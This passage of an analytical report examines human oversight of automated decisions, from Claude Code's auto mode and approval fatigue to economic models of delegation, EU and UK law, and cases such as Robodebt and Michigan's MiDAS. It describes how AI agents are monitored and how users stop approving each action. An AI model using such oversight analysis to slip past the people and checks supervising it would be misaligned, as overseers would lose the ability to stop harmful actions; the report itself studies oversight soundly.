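*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, compares new users of Claude Code with experienced ones. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.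 The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds.

Anthropic thinks the rise in automatic approval reflects a change in how users supervise rather than a loss of vigilance, because someone who approves every command can refuse a bad one and seldom needs to interrupt. In the terms used earlier, users who switched to automatic approval moved from in the loop to on the loop.

A rough calculation shows how much this change of method could explain. Suppose that users interrupt m per cent of turns when they approve commands themselves and a per cent when they don't, however experienced they are. If sessions have similar numbers of turns, then:

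new users: 0.8m + 0.2a = 5

experienced users: 0.6m + 0.4a = 9

The solution is m = 1 and a = 21, so users would have to interrupt 21 times as often when the agent runs by itself, which is hard to believe. Experienced users therefore probably also interrupt more within the same kind of session. Anthropic suggests that they may be watching more closely, but acknowledges that they may instead be giving the agent harder tasks that need more correction.

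The reasons users interrupt an agent matter more than how often they do it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Other users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Anthropic does not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have stopped one. The interruptions are good evidence that people follow the agent's progress, but they do little to show that people would notice a command about to delete their data.

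Users who watch an agent instead of approving each action have to notice a mistake in time to stop it, and a deletion can take less than a second. Watching therefore suits tasks where mistakes develop slowly or the user can undo them.

The comparison doesn't prove that individuals change with experience. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred to let the agent run from the start.

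Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* is less confident than the February study about users watching agents instead of approving each action. It says approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, but warns that stepping in only when the agent goes off track "too is fallible". The user must be technical and attentive enough to notice, which gets harder as commands become more elaborate and people run several agents at once. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and some now watch the work through these tools.

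An agent can also involve the user by asking a question. The February study found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic counted these pauses as an important kind of oversight. But auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The February figures may therefore overstate how often users now get this chance to intervene.

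### How asking stopped being the default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview on the Team plan, and users had to turn it on. Anthropic recommended it for isolated environments and intended it mainly for people who would otherwise skip the prompts altogether. The 14 August change of default initially excluded enterprise and cloud customers to give their administrators time to review it.

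Auto mode was the general default by 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the new version. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the default for sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, on every plan and provider. One exception is organisations that use a special configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, where sessions still start with manual approval. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on its individual and team plans would also default to auto mode from the next week.

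That last step affects many people who don't write code. Anthropic's engineers had already argued that office workers shouldn't have to judge shell commands, which is a good reason to replace the approval prompt. But office workers are also less likely than programmers to notice when an agent makes a mistake, so for them, watching the agent is a poorer substitute for approving each action.

Habits also changed quickly. In an interview that the programmer Simon Willison published in July, an Anthropic employee recalled reading permission prompts when Opus 4 was new, but said "I don't even remember pressing yes and allow".

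A default matters more than an option because it also applies to people who never make a choice. Let u be the share of users who never touch the setting, and p the share of the others who would choose auto mode. The share of all users in auto mode is then:

as an option: (1 − u) × p

as the default: u + (1 − u) × p

Making auto mode the default switches every user who has not chosen a mode, and no one else. Vonk (2026) makes this point in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, having switched voluntarily in June and accepted the blame if anything went wrong. A person who starts in auto mode without having thought about it has not accepted that blame.

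What these users gain or lose depends on what they did before:

| Before the change | Afterwards, if the user does nothing |
|---|---|
| Read each prompt | An automated check replaces the user's own |
| Approved prompts unread | An automated check replaces an empty one |
| Wrote a broad standing permission | An automated check applies, because auto mode sets such permissions aside |
| Set sessions to start with prompts off | Prompts stay off |

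The new default therefore adds protection for many people who had weakened the old check. It does least for people who had set their sessions to start with no check, the group for whom Anthropic first built auto mode. The people most likely to be worse off are those who read their prompts. Anthropic's figures don't show how many there were, but at most 38 per cent of users had never bypassed the prompts or told the agent to stop asking, and some of those had presumably been approving prompts without reading them.

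### Who decides how much to delegate

A principal wants a task done and decides how much of it to delegate, but a default can split these roles between two parties. A developer who switches to auto mode fills both roles. If the developer never considers the setting, Anthropic has decided how much human approval the developer's task needs. Claude Code shows a notice the first time this happens, so the user can object, but continuing after a notice is weak evidence that the user made a decision.

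Employers can take the choice away from both the user and the vendor. Garner Health, another of Anthropic's customers, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes requirements that the company's administrators set and its staff cannot override, including one that keeps the agent inside its sandbox. In both companies, the employer is the principal. An individual customer has no employer to make the choice, and Anthropic decides which modes exist and can withdraw auto mode remotely. When such a customer leaves the setting alone, the vendor is in practice the principal for the decision about oversight.

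OpenAI's own developers moved just as quickly, although in May the company's automated reviewer was still off by default. A week after releasing it, Trębacz and colleagues reported that sessions using it already accounted for most of the text that OpenAI's staff processed with the Codex desktop app. Those sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often. The share of text probably overstates the share of staff using the reviewer, because long unattended sessions process more text.

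Customers don't always know that an automated reviewer is running. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer reports that the reviewer accounted for far more activity than the models the organisation had chosen, and asks what triggers it and whether it can be disabled. One post can't show how common this is, but a customer who doesn't know what the reviewer does is unlikely to have decided to rely on it.

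There is still little independent research on what users want. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. When it sent an email to a professor, the students rated their wish to be asked first at 4.65 out of 5, and their trust fell to 3.10, the lowest for any task. They didn't react the same way when it checked an assignment before submission, which had higher stakes but a result they could verify. They also disliked the agent acting without showing them first, even when they rated the outcome a success. The students were new to such agents and worked for less than an hour, so they had little time to grow tired of being asked.

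They seem to have wanted approval mainly for actions that other people would see and nobody could undo. Such actions are rare. In the February study, Anthropic's model classified only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through the company's public programming interface as irreversible. If an agent could reliably identify irreversible actions and asked for approval only for those, it would interrupt its user once every 125 actions. Many users who stop approving every action might keep such a rare prompt.

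Kulveit and colleagues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expected users to stop approving every action, and the usage figures support them. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that people will keep control by other means, but the evidence for this is weaker, because users' interruptions show that they are present but not that they would stop serious harm. Anthropic could test this by keeping manual approval as the default for a random group of consenting new users and showing both groups harmless imitations of dangerous commands over several months. If experienced users who only watched the agent stopped at least as many of these commands in time as those who answered approval prompts, then people could give up approving each action without losing oversight. The experiment would also show how many people choose auto mode when it isn't the default.

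## Cost, competition, liability and law

Whether a human check survives depends only partly on what decision-makers want. A firm may not be able to afford to have a person approve every action, even if its manager wants that. A manager who would gladly automate may risk a fine for doing so.

### What a check costs in wages and waiting

When an AI agent has to wait for a reviewer, the delay can easily cost more than the reviewer's wages. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about the company's customers, describes Kai Zhou, a Nuro engineer who keeps three or four sessions running at once. One agent that Zhou started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and had three code changes ready in the morning. If it had stopped to ask for permission at 10:05 p.m., it could have sat idle all night.

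Anthropic has published two measurements of the gain. Under auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. And among team and enterprise customers, users of auto mode submit about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposals to merge a finished change into shared code. A simple formula shows how the two might fit together:

share of time the agent works = w ÷ (w + d)

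Here w is the time between interruptions and d is how long the agent waits for an answer. If auto mode multiplies w by nine and changes nothing else, output rises by 25 per cent only if the agent used to spend about 22 per cent of its time waiting. That share is believable for a developer who looks away between prompts, but much too high for one who answers within a couple of seconds.

The 25 per cent figure probably overstates the effect of auto mode. These users chose the setting, and those with long, well-defined tasks have the most reason to choose it and may already have been submitting more changes. Some users also turn auto mode off for delicate work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, checks each step by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Manual approval therefore looks less productive partly because people use it for some of the slowest work. The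 number of pull requests is also a poor measure of value, since somebody still has to review each one and the extra ones may be small.

If auto mode caused the whole difference, a firm that kept its prompts would need five developers to submit as much as a rival's four. The general argument from competition relies on gaps like this. But the firm could close most of the gap by dropping prompts for routine commands and keeping them for dangerous ones, as Kunsman does.

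### Where seconds decide

In air defence, human approval can be impractical simply because it takes too long. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2016 count in which more than thirty states already had air, rocket and missile defences that could run autonomously under human supervision.

Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 700 metres a second. The missile will arrive in about 29 seconds. If an interceptor must launch at least 10 seconds before impact, and an officer needs 8 seconds to judge and approve each launch, the officer can approve only two. If an attacker fires four missiles, two get through. Even a navy that values human judgement highly can't require an officer to approve each launch and still protect the ship from such an attack.

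Rivalry is harsher in air defence than in software, because an enemy can design an attack to outrun the officer. The officer then supervises the system instead of approving each shot, but still decides when to switch on the autonomous mode. That decision matters a great deal, because the system might mistake an airliner for a missile, and the passengers would have had no say in how fast the defence should act. A benefit claim can wait a day for a caseworker, so the argument from speed doesn't apply to most office decisions.

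### Paying for a person's effort

A principal may have a purely selfish reason to leave decisions with a person. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, start from the worry that people stop trying when a machine does the thinking. Their model has a principal, an employee and an AI system, and runs in four steps:

1. The principal gives the final say to the employee or to the AI.
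2. The employee decides how hard to investigate. Effort, e, is the chance that the employee finds out what each option is worth, and more effort costs the employee more.
3. The AI finds out with probability E, at no extra cost.
4. Whichever of them lacks the final say reports what it has found, and the other one chooses. If neither has found anything, they keep to a safe option worth nothing.

The employee and the principal want somewhat different things. The principal's favourite option is worth B to the principal, while the employee's favourite is worth only αB, where α lies between 0 and 1. A lorry driver, for instance, might prefer a route through a friend's town. Similarly, the employee gets only a fraction β of the best personal result when the principal's favourite wins. The AI recommends the principal's favourite whenever it finds it. The principal can therefore expect:

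employee decides: eαB + (1 − e)EB

AI decides: EB + (1 − E)eαB

An employee who has the final say investigates more, because they gain more from it. If the AI decides, the employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, which happens in a fraction 1 − E of cases. If the employee's effort were the same either way, it would be better for the AI to decide, because its choice is better whenever both have found something.

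The following figures use the paper's simplest assumption about the cost of effort, with illustrative values of 0.9 for α, 0.5 for β and 100 for B:

| Chance that the AI finds the answer | Effort if the employee decides | Value to the principal | Effort if the AI decides | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90 | 100% | 90 |
| 50% | 75% | 80 | 50% | 72.5 |
| 80% | 60% | 86 | 20% | 83.6 |
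| 95% | 52.5% | 92.4 | 5% | 95.2 |

With these values, the employee should keep the final say until the AI finds the answer 87.5 per cent of the time. The table also shows why a principal might choose a less reliable AI, or none. A system that finds the answer half the time leaves the principal worse off than having no system, because the employee's reduced effort loses more than the AI adds.

The second result depends on the assumption that an employee without an AI always finds the answer. If the employee would find it only 60 per cent of the time, a better AI always helps the principal, although the employee should still keep the final say up to the same 87.5 per cent threshold. This more realistic assumption may therefore undermine the case for deliberately using a worse AI, but it does not undermine the case for human authority.

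As the AI approaches perfection, the employee's effort has less to add and the reason for keeping a person disappears. Athey and colleagues expect such systems to replace people. The reason disappears sooner if the employee's aims are far from the principal's. Once E is at least as large as α, the AI should decide no matter how hard the employee would have worked. A developer working alone has nobody else to motivate, so the argument hardly applies to permission prompts.

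Few buyers would deliberately order a worse model. Athey and colleagues also consider an AI biased towards options the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to avoid them. The planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend seem to give reviewers a similar reason to work harder, because they know that some answers are wrong, without making the system's real output worse.

In a related model, keeping a person makes decisions worse when what they know doesn't outweigh the difference between their aims and the organisation's. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) uses the example of a child protection service in Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment and social workers decide the cases below a threshold. Suppose the service wants to investigate whenever the chance of harm exceeds 20 per cent,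 but an overworked social worker does so only above 40. The algorithm puts a case at 30. If the worker's own information would move the estimate to either 10 or 60, the worker and the service would agree on what to do in both cases, so the worker should decide. If it would move the estimate only to 15 or 35, the worker would close the case either way, and the service does better by ordering the investigation itself. A rule that put a person in charge of every case would do harm in the second situation.

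### Who takes the blame

Liability law can make those who use AI agents more careful without making them keep human oversight. A firm that must pay for the harm its agent does will want the check that prevents the most harm for the money, which may be an automated one. British regulators lean towards this kind of rule for personal data. An official at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warned in October 2026 that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Heaton (2026) explains in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that responsibility lies with the business that uses the agent and mostly not with the company that built it.

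If the rule instead puts the blame on the nearest human, the principal has a reason to keep an overseer who has no power to intervene. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the system's makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers.

A firm can save money by employing someone to sign off on every AI decision, even if that person prevents no errors. Suppose the firm's system makes 10,000 decisions a year, and one in 1,000 causes $50,000 of damage, for a total of $500,000. Without a human signatory, the firm pays for all of it. With one, suppose the firm avoids 40 per cent of the cost because the signatory bears it or the victims go uncompensated. The firm then saves $200,000 a year, before paying the signatory's salary.

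It is less clear how often firms can shift blame this way. Employers in many countries are liable for their employees' mistakes, so a company gains little in court by blaming its own clerk, though it may still protect its reputation. Blaming the human works better when that person is a customer, as in the Tesla Autopilot crashes. Crootof and colleagues list liability rules among both the laws that encourage a human in the loop and those that discourage one. A hospital might fear a lawsuit if its doctor overruled a program that turned out to be right.

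Liability therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that carelessness will become expensive, but it gives much less reason to hope that a person will do the checking. A principal will give people time, information and the power to refuse if it keeps them for their usefulness, but it has no reason to if it keeps them to take the blame.

### What European and British law require

Legislators can also require human oversight directly. Crootof and colleagues cite a count of more than forty government policies in the United States that call for human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. The most ambitious requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems but not ordinary coding agents. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk systems, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates a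 person's credit.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
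- stop it safely

This mostly describes a person on the loop. Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision, and it sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. That rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

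None of this binds anyone yet. An amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), is that the technical standards firms need in order to comply were late, and most are still unfinished. The amendment kept the wording of Article 14, but the text (Council of the EU, 2026) requires the European Commission to specify where AI in certain regulated products can be exempt from some of the Act's requirements, potentially including Article 14, because product law protects people equally well. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls the changes more cosmetic than real.

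Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already restricts decisions that significantly affect a person if no human was meaningfully involved. In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber almost €825 million under the GDPR. This was the second-largest penalty in the law's history, according to Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the regulator's deputy chair: "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." The fine also covered Uber's failure to inform drivers properly. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed,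 according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

If a review takes ten minutes of staff time at €40 an hour, the fine would have paid for about 124 million reviews. Even a 1 per cent chance of such a fine would have justified more than a million reviews. But the penalty came at least four years after the conduct, and a company under pressure this quarter may give a fine that distant less weight.

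The EU may yet change Article 22. In October 2026, its member states agreed their position on a wider revision of the GDPR, but White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes this as the start of negotiations, so the restriction still applies.

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime built on safeguards. A company may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

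| Rule | Where the person comes in | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Able to watch, override and stop a high-risk system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Involved before a significant decision, with exceptions | In force, revision under negotiation |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Available afterwards if the affected person asks | In force since February 2026 |

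In Britain, then, many organisations can replace a check on every decision with a check on the decisions that people contest. If 500 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, a reviewer who checks them all and catches 13.6 per cent of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did, would correct 68. If one wronged person in ten complains and a human corrects every such case, the new arrangement corrects 50 with a small fraction of the work. But a reviewer who checked every decision and caught 60 per cent of the errors, about the rate in Yan's experiment, would correct 300. The right to contest is also least useful to people who don't know that a decision was wrong or can't face the paperwork.

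In both the EU and the UK, the rules on automated decisions depend heavily on whether human involvement is "meaningful". The law firm Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* explains that the UK rules don't cover a decision if a reviewer has real discretion over it, but do if the reviewer merely approves the system's output. A principal might therefore keep a reviewer simply to avoid the safeguards, and has an interest in calling that reviewer's work meaningful. The ICO (2026) has found evidence of "inconsistent implementation" on this point. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) says its final guidance was still to come in mid-November.

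### When somebody else bears the harm

A principal that doesn't bear the harm will remove too many checks, and how many depends on s, the share of the prevented harm that would otherwise have fallen on the principal:

the principal keeps the check if: s × harm prevented > cost of the check

everyone together gains from it if: harm prevented > cost of the check

In the earlier example of a benefits office, even a caseworker with a poor catch rate prevented an average of $6.80 of harm per claim. If reviewing a claim takes six minutes at $40 an hour, it costs $4, which is less than the harm it prevents. But most of that harm would fall on the claimants. If the agency would bear only 30 per cent of it, through appeals and corrections, the review saves the agency $2.04 and costs it $4. An agency that considers only its own budget therefore drops the review. Over 50,000 claims, this saves the agency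 $98,000 but leaves the agency and claimants together $140,000 worse off.

Compensation or fines could correct this by raising s above 59 per cent, the point at which the agency's interest matches the public's. The penalty has to account for undetected violations. If a regulator finds one violation in twenty, a fine equal to the harm makes the principal bear only 5 per cent of it on average.

Conscience and working relationships also lead some people to keep human oversight. When Claude reviews a colleague's code, Zhou turns off auto mode and reads each comment before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both examples come from customers whom Anthropic chose to feature, and both precautions protect people who could complain in person. They are weak evidence that a firm would take as much care over a stranger's benefit claim.

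The mismatch can also make principals keep too many checks. An agency that expects newspapers to attack it for a machine's mistake, but not for a clerk's, may make every applicant wait three weeks for a signature that adds nothing. The applicants suffer from the delay, just as they would from an error.

The evidence so far partly supports both sides of the dispute about competition. Uber's fine shows that law can make removing people extremely expensive, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Britain's change and the EU's postponement fit better with Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that costly limits will weaken, although late standards explain part of the EU's delay. The British reform allows an unusually good test. Researchers could follow lenders and recruiters that operate in both the UK and the EU, and count how many decisions, before and after February 2026, were reviewed by someone with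 the power to change the result. If the British branches dropped these reviews and the EU branches kept them, the law had been keeping them in place. If both dropped them at the same rate, cost mattered more than law. If neither dropped them, the firms had their own reasons to keep people.

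## What happened where human checks were removed

Australia and Michigan took people out of decisions about benefits years before Britain relaxed its rules, and official inquiries have documented the results. Wimbledon and the payments company Klarna also replaced people with machines, with much less harm. These four cases show how long the errors lasted and what ended them, but not how often removing human checks goes wrong. Inquiries are held after disasters, and hardly anyone writes about a removal that caused no problems.

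### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services used to compare the earnings that people on benefits had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. It treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. Each year, compliance officers contacted the people behind the 20,000 or so most suspicious files. If that didn't explain the difference, they required the employer to give more detail about its payments. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces this account from the overview by the royal commission that later investigated the Robodebt scheme.

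The department's staff proposed automating nearly all of this work. The government wanted to reduce spending and expected the package containing the scheme, later known as Robodebt, to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The social services minister, Scott Morrison, authorised further development in February 2015, and a cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Under the new process, people had to go online to explain any mismatch. If they confirmed the tax office's figure or didn't reply, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had reported, often a whole year, and calculated a debt.

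Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses the job, and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. The system assumes that this person earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. If, to simplify, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the supposed overpayment is:

13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$5,525

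The person owes nothing, but could receive a demand for this amount plus a 10 per cent penalty.

Australian law based the benefit on what a person actually earned each fortnight. In 2014, government lawyers had warned that averaging might not comply with this rule. The proposal sent to cabinet didn't mention averaging and said the scheme needed no new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the proposal.

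The full online version started in September 2016, after a limited release to about 1,000 people. The department was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. It left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online, although in earlier pilots only about 40 per cent had made contact at all. By late January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had dealt with.

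From December 2016, newspapers and social media carried many accounts of people whose debts were demonstrably wrong, some of whom had first heard of them from debt collectors. The department paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it. It restarted the system after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, concluded in April that the system followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

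People could also appeal to a tribunal, and some won because averaging alone could not prove what they had earned. The department corrected their cases but continued to use averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. Two Federal Court cases forced a change, and on 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. The announcement came three years and two months after the full launch and nearly three years after the first wave of press reports.

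The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts worth A$1.75 billion. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts the number of people facing unlawful demands at about 433,000. The New Daily (2026) reports that some people went without food or took their own lives because of the debts, and that a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million in June 2026. The total cost to the government is now more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), and that exceeds what the whole package was supposed to save.

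Nobody knows the scheme's true error rate. Every debt based only on averaging lacked a legal basis, but some of the people affected had probably been overpaid, and the department never established how many.

The royal commission's report on Robodebt, quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the online system calculated debts and notified people. The more important loss was the officers' duty to get evidence from the employer before claiming that somebody owed money. In a manual version that the department ran in 2015, staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax office's figures when people didn't respond. An officer following that rule would have raised the same false debts, only more slowly. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* is therefore only partly right to sum up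 the report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop."

The old process would also have protected people by being slow. At 20,000 files a year, it would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people, and a court would presumably have intervened long before then. This is the friction role that Crootof and colleagues describe, although nobody had designed the old process for that purpose.

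People returned to the robodebt process in stages. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff while the scheme was still running, though mainly to handle enquiries. In 2023 the next government said it had created thousands of permanent posts (InDaily Queensland, *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink*, 2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and a body with the power to audit them, but it didn't recommend that a person approve every decision.

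### Michigan's fraud detector

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, replaced staff who had decided whether people claiming unemployment benefit had committed fraud. The agency that bought it was under financial pressure, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3 per cent after the 2008 crisis, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. The system cost $47 million, and a state report described it as designed to work without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016).

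From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, MiDAS decided cases without human backup, including some that dated back to 2007. Government Technology reports that the agency has acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people in that period, or around 900 a month.

The best-known figure for the system's error rate, 93 per cent, comes from a state review described in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The figure applies only to the cases reviewed, which were some of the 53,633 that the system flagged for fraud. The agency also reviewed about 28,000 fraud findings in which people had played some part, and found a lower but still significant error rate. That suggests the human involvement helped, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

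An earlier audit had pointed to the same problem. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. Appeals are normally a poor guide to a system's accuracy, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than guilty ones, but the state's own review found almost the same rate. The agency could have treated the appeals as a warning, but it had also made them harder to bring. The auditor found that it had not properly notified people of the accusations, so many couldn't appeal in time.

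In August 2015, state officials were still defending the system, saying it was saving money and rooting out fraud, while criticism grew from people who worked with the accused (Michigan Public, 2015). Both views could seem true to the people who held them. The agency's statistics count an uncontested false accusation as a fraud detected and a sum recovered, so each one makes the system look better to an agency that judges it by those totals.

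Once the agency accepted the problem, it restored a human check fairly quickly. In autumn 2015 it said employees would start double-checking the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The people affected waited nearly nine years for a settlement that compensated them and committed Michigan to involving a human in every fraud determination.

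### Line judges at Wimbledon

Tennis replaced its line judges more gradually. From 2007 to 2024, line judges at Wimbledon called balls in or out, and players could challenge a call and have a video review decide (Lethbridge Herald, 2025). Everyone in the stadium could see the result. In 2025 the All England Club, which runs the tournament, replaced the line judges with a live electronic system, having said beforehand that it wanted the greatest possible accuracy. Other tournaments had used such systems since 2018, and by 2025 the French Open was the only Grand Slam tournament that still had line judges.

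Within a week, the new system failed on Centre Court. On 6 July, somebody turned it off by mistake on one side of the court, and it missed three calls in one game, according to the BBC's *'Human error'*. On one point, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova saw Sonay Kartal's shot land well out and stopped playing. The umpire halted the match, made a phone call and had the point replayed. Pavlyuchenkova lost the replayed point and the game but won the match, the WTA reports.

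After this failure of automation, the club apologised and, by the next day, had removed one more human control, the operators' ability to switch off the ball tracking by hand (PBS News' *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system*). This was sensible on a tennis court, where an umpire can stop play without touching the tracking system, but the same change would be dangerous for an AI agent whose operator has no other way to stop it.

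Two days later the system called a "fault" in the middle of a rally, and the players had to replay the point (Burges Salmon, *Fault or future*, 2025). Emma Raducanu thought some calls were wrong, according to The 42's *Wimbledon officials apologise after line-calling tech is turned off in error*, and Karen Khachanov found the courts too big and lonely without line judges (RNZ, 2025). The club said it still had full confidence in the technology's accuracy. That is weak evidence because the club chose the technology, but electronic calling has spread to three of the four biggest tournaments, which suggests that organisers found the occasional failures tolerable.

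The All England Club removed the line judges, who had made each call, but kept other people involved. The club said it relied on operators, a review official and the technology working together. An umpire also remained in the chair and could interrupt the match.

### A company that started hiring again

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, handed much of its customer service to an AI assistant and later brought some people back. In February 2024 it announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, and that the time to resolve a request had dropped from 11 minutes to under two.

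In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. It no longer relied on AI alone for difficult conversations, but it kept its AI assistant and automated more of its customer service overall. In November 2025, it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

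Averages can hide this kind of problem. Suppose customers rate human service at 4.0 out of 5, and the assistant raises the rating to 4.3 for the nine in ten with simple questions but lowers it to 2.0 for the rest. The average rises to 4.07, even though one customer in ten now gets much worse service. Klarna hasn't said this happened, but it would explain how a company could report equal satisfaction and later regret the quality.

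Klarna's agents mostly did the work themselves rather than checking a machine's decisions, so this case is a looser comparison with human oversight than the others. It is still an example of a commercial correction, made without a court order. About 15 months passed between the announcement and the interview. Unlike people who depend on a benefits agency, Klarna's customers can take their business elsewhere.

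### Do people lose the skill?

An organisation can restore a human check only if somebody can still do the work. The most discussed evidence that people lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting these growths. Afterwards, examinations were randomly assigned, by date, to be done with or without the AI.

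The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the system arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, then for about one in every 17 patients examined, the doctors found no adenoma where they previously would have.

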